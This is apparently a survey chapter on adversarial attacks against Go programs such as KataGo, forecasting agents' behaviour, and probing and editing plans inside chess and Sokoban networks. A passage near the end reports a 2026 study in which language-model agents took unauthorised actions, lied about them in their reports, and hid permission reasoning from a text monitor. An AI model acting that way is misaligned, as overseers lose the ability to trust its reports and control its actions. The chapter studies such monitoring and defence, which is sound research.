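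A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this adversary completely, so Wang and colleagues trained another against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. If each side plays black equally often, equilibrium play wins half the games, so this result implies that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

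The adversary's win rate fell slowly as KataGo searched more, from 82% of 50 games at a million visits to 72% of 50 games at ten million, where a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. KataGo also chose a losing move in all five positions where the researchers gave it a billion visits. Each position came from a game it had lost, at the last point where it could still have won.

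In Go, a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its *liberties*. The adversary first makes a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. The encirclement began on move 74, and until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. Typically, KataGo's estimate was over 99% for most of the game and often fell only one move before the capture.

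The adversary played over 2,300 games against people on a public Go server and ranked at about the level of a novice. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single ranking of strength can predict all three results.

Other superhuman Go programs share this weakness. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still modeled them as KataGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat those programs.

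People did much better with the same idea. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the strongest available on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the ring against several more programs.

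### Why the network misjudges rings

The ring itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and changed or moved one or two stones so that the ring no longer closed. The best move and the safety of every group stayed the same, and the score changed by at most a point, but KataGo's evaluation changed greatly. The two versions of a position also produced very different activity in a few of the 256 channels of layer 26. A later KataGo trained on such positions differed from the older one in the same channels. However, the two networks began to differ several layers earlier, so the error may start before layer 26 and only be most visible there.

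*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports an explanation proposed by David Wu, KataGo's creator. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, meaning that each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu suggests that it learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups. For example, a network could count liberties by passing running totals from each stone to the next. That would work on a group that branches like a tree, but on a ring the totals could travel round and include the same liberties more than once. Large rings in danger of capture are so rare in normal games that training would hardly ever penalise the mistake. The results of breaking the ring fit this explanation, but they do not show that the network counts this way.

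### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of making a Go program robust. KataGo's developers had been using one of them since December 2022, starting a small share of self-play games from positions with a ring. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon became almost immune to the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had at least twice as much of this training as the May 2023 network.

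They also trained KataGo and the adversary in alternation for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. For the last defence, they replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, whose layers can directly relate any two points on the board, and trained it from scratch in self-play.

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to victim's |
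|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | A "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | A bigger, longer ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | A bigger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
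| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long ring among many threatened stones | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This lets the adversary revive a dead group.

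The defences made attacks harder. The long-ring attack won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and after each round of the arms race KataGo usually beat every adversary it had already faced. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. The final version also played worse in general, losing 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

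KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning what they have in common. The differences look minor to a person, and the same defence, capturing the small group inside before losing the ring, works against all of them.

The transformer result is better evidence about the cause of the weakness than about how much compute an attack needs. The transformer had much less training than KataGo, and its adversary had used over four times as much compute in total, most of it inherited from the attack on KataGo. But the transformer also misjudged rings, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that mixing convolutional and transformer layers helped. In 720 games that started with a ring already on the board, the original adversary beat the paper's convolutional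 network 70.44% of the time and its mixed network 23.91% of the time. However, that adversary had trained against KataGo, and the results for the other defences suggest that one trained against the mixed network would do better.

The rarity of threatened rings in both human games and self-play is a likelier explanation for these failures than self-play itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play because an agent that only meets an equal that plays the same way has little incentive to explore unusual positions. But Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on a million human games instead, and the convolutional one still failed.

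Both Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that approximate equilibrium play, as the poker programs do, or that train against a varied population of opponents, but their experiments did not test these. Finding weaknesses with less computation would also let designers train against more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which a policy does badly, without training an attacker. It is fast and works with any type of agent, but a real opponent would still have to bring those situations about.

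### What an attacker's games say about ordinary ones

One could object that these games are artificial. People had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. Someone who reviews games with KataGo will rarely see a threatened ring. Besides, no program can play a game as complicated as Go perfectly, so a specially trained opponent was bound to find some weakness.

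KataGo's long clean record does not rule out a serious weakness. Suppose one ordinary game in 1,000 depends on a threatened ring of stones, and KataGo loses all of those games. This lowers its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which hardly any test would detect. An opponent who knows how to build the ring can make nearly every game depend on it. A policy's average strength therefore puts no useful limit on how badly it can do against an opponent trying to beat it.

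Finding the weakness took the equivalent of more than 2,000 days of computing on one high-end graphics processor, but Pelrine needed only the game records to exploit it. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could find a weakness in an open program and then use it against a closed one that they cannot query. An adversary's games can also help designers by revealing a flaw simple enough for people to understand and describe, even if they cannot interpret the network.

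Every practical Go program has some weakness, but this one is unusual. Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could never take over and consistently get a much better result. KataGo could meet this standard and still lose to a perfect player, but it does not meet it now, because an amateur who took over at the right moment would save the ring almost every time.

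The objection is stronger outside zero-sum games. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In a cooperative task, an adversary can also bring the score to zero by refusing to do its part, which reveals nothing about the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports this in a coin-collecting game, where the ordinary adversary collected no coins and every victim scored zero. The paper's method requires the adversary to act rationally, which rules out such sabotage. Adversaries trained this way still found weaknesses in fixed policies, and agents trained against them were more robust to attack. Searching for weaknesses can therefore be useful in cooperative settings too, provided that the adversary behaves like a plausible partner.

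## Predicting what a policy will do next

A driver about to pull out in front of a self-driving car needs to know what the car will do in the next few seconds. Training an adversary can reveal that the car's policy fails somewhere, but it doesn't provide this forecast. People can forecast an agent's behaviour by watching it, fitting a model to its past behaviour, running a copy of its policy in a simulator, or examining the computation behind its current action.

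### Next actions and coming events

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define two forecasting tasks for a trained policy that no longer changes. In *action prediction*, the forecaster sees the current state S_t and action A_t, and estimates how likely each possible sequence of the next L actions is:

P(A_{t+1}, A_{t+2}, …, A_{t+L} | S_t, A_t)

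In *event prediction*, the forecaster names an event g, such as running a red light, and estimates how likely it is to happen at least once within L steps:

P(g happens at some step from t+1 to t+L | S_t, A_t)

A copy of the policy is not enough to compute either probability, because the policy gives an action for each state, but nobody knows yet which states the agent will reach.

A policy's actions can be hard to predict even when their outcome is easy to predict, and vice versa. The grid robot's path is hard to predict, for example, but it is certain to arrive within ten steps. Conversely, a forecaster may be sure that a car will brake on an icy road without knowing whether it will stop in time.

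The tasks also need different scores. Chung and colleagues count an action forecast as correct only if all L actions are right. For events, plain accuracy can mislead, because if an event happens in 5% of cases, a forecaster that always says "no" is right 95% of the time. Chung and colleagues therefore score event forecasts with the *F1 score*, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of "yes" forecasts that were correct and R is the share of events that were forecast. A forecaster that catches 80% of the events and is right in half of its "yes" forecasts scores about 0.62, while one that always says "no" scores 0.

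### What people can tell by watching

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) compared how well people predict a learned policy with how well they predict another person. In their video game, a player has to land a spaceship between two flags within a time limit. They adjusted the game so that a trained agent and a human operator succeeded equally often, but the two still flew differently. The human usually steadied the ship above the gap and then came down, while the agent tended to land outside the flags and slide along the ground into the gap.

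After 30 practice rounds, 119 students watched the first half to three quarters of 20 landings each by the agent and the human, and guessed whether each landing would succeed. They earned money for correct guesses but got no feedback between guesses. They guessed correctly about 59% of the time for the agent and about 68% for the human. The gap was about the same whether or not the students knew which player they were watching, so it came from how the players flew rather than from the students' beliefs about machines.

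Students who watched the agent fly predicted its landings no better than someone who always answered "success" would have, since 60% of the recorded landings succeeded, though the students could not easily have known that rate.

The students also didn't notice the difference in their accuracy. When asked how many guesses they had got right, they gave about the same number for both players. Students who were better at landing the ship themselves expected to be better forecasters, but they were not. Training overseers to do a machine's job may therefore not make them better at predicting what it will do. However, the study included few real experts, since only about one in ten of the students' own landings succeeded. It also didn't test how quickly people would learn the sliding manoeuvre if they could see how each landing ended.

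People who watch an agent also form beliefs about why it acts as it does. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, showed 34 people recruited online videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One robot learned to clean a room without breaking vases, and the other to push a box of medicine across a table. Participants judged the robots' progress well, including which one was ahead at each stage, but their explanations were much less reliable. One participant thought that the cleaning robot "split the room into four quadrants" and worked through them. The robot used a simple method that stores an estimated value for each move in each situation and does not represent quadrants. In earlier interviews with nine people, one inferred that an agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety.

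An observer who believes that a robot is careful will expect it to be careful around a child as well as a vase, even though its training may give no reason to think so. But Hilpert and colleagues did not ask observers to predict what the robot would do, so we can only guess how much such beliefs make predictions less accurate. They also encouraged observers to describe the robot in human terms by asking, in their questionnaire, what goals and knowledge it had.

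### Models fitted to past behaviour

A forecaster with records of an agent's behaviour can use behaviour cloning, which means training a model to imitate the agent. Given the current situation, the model outputs a probability for each possible next action. Carroll and colleagues used this method to model people playing Overcooked. Researchers call this kind of prediction *opponent modelling* when the aim is to choose a good reply in a game. Behaviour cloning alone needs many records of the particular agent, and it provides little basis for predicting actions in situations that the records do not cover.

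In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built ToMnet, a network that can predict an agent's behaviour from only a few observations because it has already learned how agents of that sort tend to behave. The name comes from *theory of mind*, the psychologists' term for reasoning about what others believe and want. ToMnet has three parts. One summarises the agent's past episodes, another summarises the agent's behaviour so far in the current episode, and the third combines both summaries with the current state to predict the agent's next action, the object it will end up taking and the squares it will visit.

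How much a few observations are worth depends on the population. In the simplest experiment, each agent chose among five moves with fixed probabilities of its own. The ideal forecaster, after seeing an agent make one move, gives that move a probability of

(1 + α) / (1 + 5α)

the next time, where a small α means that most agents in the population nearly always repeat a favourite move. With α at 0.01, a single step to the left makes another step left 96% likely. With α at 3, it makes it only 25% likely, barely above the 20% of a blind guess. ToMnets came close to the ideal forecast for the population they had trained on, but did worse on others. A forecaster used to creatures of habit will read far too much into one move by an erratic agent.

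In a harder test, the agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to reach a marked square in a small maze and then take a preferred object. Some could not see the maze, some saw a five-by-five window around themselves but had no memory, and some had both the window and a memory. The ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and then predicted the actions of 120 others trained from different seeds. The table converts its average error into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that it gave to the action the agent took.

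| What the ToMnet used, besides the current state | Typical probability of the true action |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 |
| The current episode so far | 0.38 |
| Past episodes | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.48 |
| Both, but with another agent's past episodes | 0.18 |

Predictions are much better when the predictor knows which agent is acting, but mistaking that agent for another gives worse results than guessing evenly among the five actions, which would score 0.20. Even the best score is modest for predicting a single step.

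The ToMnet also sorted the agents that could see but not remember into two groups, a division its designers had not known about. The researchers found on inspection that the agents in one group explored the maze clockwise and those in the other anticlockwise, although they had all been trained in the same way.

A good forecast also has to account for what the agent has not seen. In some mazes, the objects swapped places when the agent reached the marked square. If this happened outside its window, the agent kept heading for where it had last seen its favourite object. The ToMnet could see the whole maze, including the swap, and still correctly predicted that the agent would go to the old spot, even when its training had included no swaps. However, it did not learn exactly where the window ended, and it somewhat overestimated how much distant changes would affect the agent.

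These experiments used grid mazes with one agent at a time and an observer who saw everything. The 120 test agents were new but had the same designs and tasks as the training agents, so the results are weak evidence of how well the approach would predict a new kind of agent. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the approach to teams, with a single model that forecasts the behavior of several types of teammate from different observers' viewpoints.

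*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes ROTE, a method that explains behaviour with short programs, such as one for patrolling counterclockwise. In a construction game, it predicted people's next actions about as well as other people did. Its accuracy fell when it observed a scripted agent for 20 steps and then predicted the agent's next ten actions in a different environment, but it still did better than the alternatives. Short programs are well suited to describing routines, but there is probably no short program that describes a policy that plays Go well.

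Better predictive models cannot remove every obstacle, because an agent's past behaviour may fit two goals that lead to different forecasts in a new situation, as with the CoinRun agent. The bounds in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* apply to anyone who predicts an agent from its behaviour alone, assuming the agent uses an internal model of the world to choose its actions.

### Forecasting with a partial view

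A warehouse robot cannot see the whole building or what its neighbour's sensors report. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method called LIAM for this situation. During training, a network receives only the learner's own observations and actions and must reconstruct what the other agent saw and did. The researchers have the correct answers at this stage because they control both agents. After training, the learner uses only its own observations and actions.

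One of LIAM's test games shows how much an agent can infer indirectly. Two agents each have to reach the landmark of their own colour, but each sees only the other's colour, so they have to tell each other by sending messages. The learner tried different messages and watched how its partner reacted. In one episode, the learner was red, but by step 7 it was treating itself as blue, and it set off for the blue landmark. It corrected itself after about ten exchanges. Over many episodes, LIAM identified both the partner's action and the learner's own colour more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

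Its accuracy was lower in two other games, one about collecting food and one about escaping predators, where the other agents were often out of sight. If their actions don't affect what the learner observes, the method can only learn an average over their possible actions. The partners and opponents also came from a fixed set of ten policies per game, all of which the learner had encountered in training. Papoudakis and colleagues leave agents that try to deceive the model for future work. Such an agent could behave like a familiar type, then act differently once the learner relied on the forecast.

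### Running a copy or reading its plan

Someone who has the policy can run it in a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts how the environment responds to actions. Each run produces a *rollout*, a simulated sequence of future states and actions, which the forecaster can use as a prediction without understanding the policy. If the policy or the environment involves chance, many rollouts can be used to estimate how likely each outcome is. The method fails when the simulation diverges from the real environment.

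The alternative is to use the agent's *inner state*, the intermediate computation that produces its current action. For an agent that searches ahead, this includes the possible futures it has just evaluated. For other agents, it may be only a list of network activations whose meaning nobody knows.

Chung and colleagues compared the two approaches in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The researchers trained four types of agent:

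- MuZero searches ahead in a learned world model, using a hand-designed search procedure.
- Thinker also has a learned world model, but it learns for itself how to use it for planning.
- DRC has neither a world model nor a search procedure, but it behaves somewhat as if it planned. For example, it does better when it has more computing steps before each move.
- IMPALA is an ordinary network with no sign of planning.

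They then recorded up to 50,000 transitions (single steps of play) from each trained agent and used them to train a separate network, the predictor, to predict the agent's next five actions. For event prediction, they painted a random empty square blue, which did not affect the game, and trained the predictor to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. They tested the predictor on another 10,000 transitions.

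The predictor got all five of MuZero's next actions right 40% of the time when it received only the current state and action, and 87% of the time when it also received the line of play that MuZero's search had explored most. If errors at each step were independent, these figures would correspond to about 83% and 97% accuracy per action. MuZero may depart from this plan because it searches again before every move. Thinker's plans gave a similar improvement.

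The activations of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately in predicting actions. They may have helped because they contain something like a plan, or simply because they represent the puzzle in a form that is easier for the predictor to learn from. Distinguishing between these explanations requires finding plans inside the network.

For the blue square, the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help the predictor. Chung and colleagues think this is because the square had no effect on the reward, so training did little to make the agents represent it. Adding IMPALA's earlier layers helped slightly, probably because those layers still contained some information about the square. The planners' world models did represent it, since the researchers had trained them to reproduce the whole image. This is an advantage for an overseer, who may care most about events that the reward leaves out.

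The researchers ran DRC and IMPALA for five steps in a learned world model and gave the predictor the resulting rollout. A single rollout was enough because the policies always took their most probable action and the world model was deterministic. Forecasts from these rollouts were more accurate, for both actions and events, than forecasts from the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the simulated puzzle was almost identical to the real one.

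However, this compares different agents as well as different methods. The researchers did not simulate MuZero or Thinker. Those agents would have had to search ahead again at every simulated step, which would require the world model to stay accurate for ten steps instead of five. The experiment therefore does not show that simulating an agent works better than reading that same agent's plan.

They then made good world models hard to learn in three ways. They shrank the world model, and in its predictions boxes went through walls and the blue square disappeared. They replaced a quarter of the agent's moves with doing nothing. They also displayed the agent up to one step away from its true position. With the second change alone, five moves in a row all go through as intended only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the time, and a simulator with no randomness cannot represent the other outcomes.

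When the model was inaccurate, action forecasts from simulation generally lost more accuracy than those from plans. A bad simulator can put the policy into situations it never met in training, where it may act very differently than usual. A planner's search is less sensitive to these errors, because it can still pick a sensible move if its values and rewards are roughly right, even when the future states it predicts are wrong. And even if the model is bad, the plan is still the one the agent is using. Neither method was consistently better at predicting events, since knowing where an agent means to go does not help much if the model gets the location of the blue square wrong.

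These results come from one single-agent puzzle with *greedy* policies, which always take their most probable action. If a policy chooses at random, even perfect access to it would yield only probabilities. The tests with poor models used only one trained agent of each type. Simulation is harder for a car, because the world model would have to generate the camera images that the policy will receive. Plans may be easier to get than simulations for a car, but only if its designers chose an agent that plans explicitly.

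### When other agents react

Nothing in Sokoban responds to the player, but in a kitchen or on a road, a policy's next action depends on what other people and machines do, so a forecaster needs a model of them too. For example, a copy of the Overcooked agent is not enough to predict whether it will stop in a corridor, because the forecaster also needs to predict which way the human cook will turn.

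Prediction errors build up faster when a policy responds to other agents. Suppose a forecaster who knows the current state predicts a robot's next action correctly 97% of the time. If errors are independent, the forecaster will get all five of the robot's next actions right 0.97⁵, or 86%, of the time. Now suppose each action depends on what a person beside the robot has just done, and the forecaster predicts the person correctly 90% of the time. The forecaster will get both right at all five steps only (0.97 × 0.90)⁵, or 51%, of the time. This estimate is pessimistic because some mistakes about the person won't change what the robot does. Making a new forecast after every step prevents old errors from accumulating, but it gives less warning.

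A forecast can change the behaviour it describes. If a car displays "I will stop" and a pedestrian steps out as a result, the car has to stop, which makes the forecast true. Between opponents, a forecast usually makes itself false. In the game with two sites, announcing that the attacker will go to B sends the defender to B, which makes A the better target. If both sides can read the forecast, only an equilibrium forecast leaves neither with a reason to deviate from it. A forecast can affect even a fixed policy's behaviour indirectly, because the policy responds to people who have read the forecast.

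Acting on a safety forecast makes it hard to check. If an overseer stops a car because a model predicts it will run a red light, nobody finds out whether it would have. Chung and colleagues warn that false alarms could lead people to shut down an agent that was not about to do anything wrong. One way to measure the error rate is to record forecasts without acting on them, preferably in a simulator or on a closed track.

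### Agents built on language models

A language model that books travel or edits files is also a policy, and often the simplest way to forecast its behaviour is to run it many times from the same starting point and count how often it takes each action. Hayler and colleagues, for example, prompted each model 100 times in Cat & Dog. This method works well for common behaviour but poorly for rare behaviour. If an action never appears in 100 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The runs also have to resemble real use, the same condition a world model has to meet.

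Asking the model what it would do takes less effort, but its answer is another output of the same network, and we can tell whether it predicts the model's behavior only by comparing it with what the model later does.

Many of these models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can use it to predict their actions, much as Chung and colleagues' predictor used MuZero's plan. *The Agent Knew* (2026) compares forecasts based on this reasoning with forecasts based on the network's activations. The agents in its tests sometimes took actions they had no permission for and then lied about them in their reports. The forecasts had to distinguish an unauthorised action from the same action taken with permission, so recognising a risky type of action was not enough.

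The score in these tests is the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every method scored about 0.5 before the agent had read the fact that decided whether it had permission, because nothing yet distinguished the two cases. Just before the action, forecasts from the agent's activations scored 0.94, but a second language model that read the written reasoning did slightly better. The text also gave a better forecast than the activations two actions earlier, while the agent was still writing its plan.

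For lies, however, activations were the better predictor. When researchers told the agents not to mention permissions in the reasoning that the monitor could see, predictions of false reports from activations scored 0.88, against 0.65 for the monitor. The estimated advantage across the four models tested is uncertain, ranging from almost nothing to 0.28. An advantage for activations still makes sense, because written reasoning helps only as far as it contains the relevant considerations. OpenAI also reported in September 2026 that written reasoning had become less reliable.

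A forecaster with a good score can still raise many false alarms. Depending on the model, the forecasts from activations flagged 84–98% of violations and 7–14% of permitted critical actions. Suppose the rates are 90% and 10%, and one critical action in 100 is a violation. Among 10,000 critical actions, the forecaster flags 90 of the 100 violations and 990 of the 9,900 permitted actions, so only about one alarm in twelve is correct. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads a person to check the action, but not if it shuts the agent down.

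## Finding plans and concepts inside a policy network

Chung and colleagues could not tell whether the activations that improved their Sokoban forecasts contained a plan. To find out, researchers have to define what counts as a plan, find one in the network, and then change it to see whether the agent behaves differently.

### Reading a concept, then editing it

The work starts with a *concept* that a computer can label, such as "White can take Black's queen" or "a box will be pushed right off this square". Researchers record the network's activations in thousands of situations and train a *probe*, a small model that predicts the label from the activations. Most probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each activation z by a learned weight w and add up the results:

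score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful one might compute the concept itself. For the same reason, they compare it with a control, such as a probe trained on the raw board or on the activations of an untrained network. If the control does equally well, the probe's accuracy does not depend on the network's training.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that a network cannot add information about a chess position, because it computes everything from its input. It can, however, change how easy that information is to use, just as rearranging a photograph's pixels in a known way makes the photograph much harder to use without losing any information. A successful probe therefore shows that the network has put some information into a form that a simple model can read.

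A probe's success in decoding information from a network does not show that the network uses that information. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, the coin was always next to the end wall. A probe trained on those levels to find the coin could work perfectly by reading the wall's position, and the agent might ignore both the coin and the wall.

Editing a network's activations tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds in them. Suppose a probe predicts that a box will go right whenever 2a − b is above zero, where a and b are two activations. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, the score is −0.2, so the probe predicts that the box won't go right. Adding 2 to a and subtracting 1 from b raises the score to 4.8, although nothing in the puzzle has changed. If the agent now pushes the box right, the network probably uses that information.

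Researchers could change the board instead of editing the network's activations, but that usually changes several concepts at once. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that cannot move out of danger without exposing its king to check. Editing the activations avoids this problem, but it can put the network in a state that no real position would produce, where its behaviour may be meaningless. Researchers therefore need controls for edits as well as for probes.

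### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely from self-play, without seeing human games. McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether its network had developed human concepts anyway. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores positions on features such as king safety and mobility, and added 116 of their own, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

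They trained a separate linear probe for every concept, at every layer of the network and at many points during its training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and probes to predict random numbers. They scored most probes by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

Probes predicted many of the concepts more accurately from the network than from the board. For Stockfish's overall score of a position, r² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer of the trained network. Many concepts began to appear after about 32,000 of the million training steps, when AlphaZero's opening moves were also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results. Early in training, the number and type of pieces on each side best predicted how AlphaZero valued a position, and king safety and mobility became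 important only later.

Linear probes detect some concepts more accurately in early layers than in the deepest one. For threats and the difference in piece counts, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. Later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

The probes could not detect some concepts at any layer, especially ones about pawns. They may have missed these because McGrath and colleagues limited how many activations each probe could use, and there are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece.

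The probes' largest errors included 12 cases in which the score read from AlphaZero was much better for White than Stockfish's own score. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring formula can ignore such a capture because its search will find it. AlphaZero's network seems to have taken the capture into account, so the probes probably reflected its evaluation correctly even though they mispredicted Stockfish's score.

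These results make it plausible that people can understand a superhuman player partly in human terms. However, McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes show only correlation. They did not edit the concepts inside AlphaZero to see whether it would play differently.

### Looking ahead without a search

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses much stronger interventions. It studies Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero and the strongest neural chess engine at the time. Leela normally combines its network with a search through possible moves. The researchers turned the search off, so any looking ahead had to happen within the network's single pass from position to move. Even without search, the network is rated above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

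They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation. To find positions that probably required looking ahead, they discarded puzzles that a weaker version of the network could solve. They also discarded puzzles that Leela got wrong, because there was no reason to expect it to represent the right continuation in those. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

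Each continuation begins with the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. Leela's network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test whether the activations for the square where the follow-up lands affect the choice of the first move.

They used *activation patching*, which replaces some of a network's activations on one position with those from a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece added or removed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, to target whatever Leela could detect and the weaker network could not.

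Patching the follow-up's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce Leela's probability for that move from, say, 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares that had no obvious reason to matter lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

They then looked for the route this information takes to the first move. Networks like Leela's pass information between squares through components called *attention heads*. In one head, a single number controls how much information flows from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers, but setting just this one to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This did more damage than zeroing all 4,095 other numbers in the same head.

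Other heads follow the moves of a particular type of piece, for example by linking a square to those a knight can reach from it. If the follow-up was a knight move, the researchers blocked information from leaving its landing square in the knight heads, so that the network could not compute what the knight would do there. Blocking the matching heads in this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads of other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

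Finally, a probe given Leela's first move identified the landing square of the follow-up with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in these puzzles, though the probe result alone would not show that Leela used the information.

The puzzles are unusual, though, in that the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, typically because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. The squares of the opponent's reply were not similarly important, and Jenner and colleagues are not sure why. One possibility is that the reply was usually obvious. They also studied only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not say whether Leela compares alternatives.

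*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several sequences of moves. How it does this depends strongly on the position.

A network may look ahead and still not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on what it calls "forgotten" puzzles to determine whether look-ahead had failed or had worked and been overridden. It concludes, according to its subtitle, that learned priors override look-ahead. So someone who read a winning line from the activations might still predict the wrong move.

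### Editing a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, researchers have read an agent's whole plan and rewritten it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied DRC, one of the two agents without a world model in the forecasting experiment. They guessed that it would plan square by square. For each square of the grid, they defined one concept for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and another for the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either concept can also be "never", meaning that the agent won't make that move.

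The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the steps of a level only after the agent had finished it. Their probes predicted both concepts far better from the activations than from the raw puzzle. A probe given only one square's activations did nearly as well as one also given the activations of neighbouring squares, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

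The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes abandons a route that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate as it waited. The agent began to benefit from such a wait at about the same point in training as the plans appeared.

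To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's activations for squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

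| Layer edited | Agent walks the long route | Same, random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied greatly from one vector to another. Disturbing the network along the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. But the probes' vectors worked much more often and more consistently, so the agent does seem to act on the plan that the probes decode.

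In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the plan is visible even without a probe. They examined another trained DRC agent, whose network has 96 *channels*, each holding one activation per square. They inspected every channel and found that 59 represent future movement. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will go right. Some channels represent moves due soon and others represent later moves, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

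Wiping these channels' memory of the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Wiping only 37 random channels from the first group still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels explains only part of the difference.

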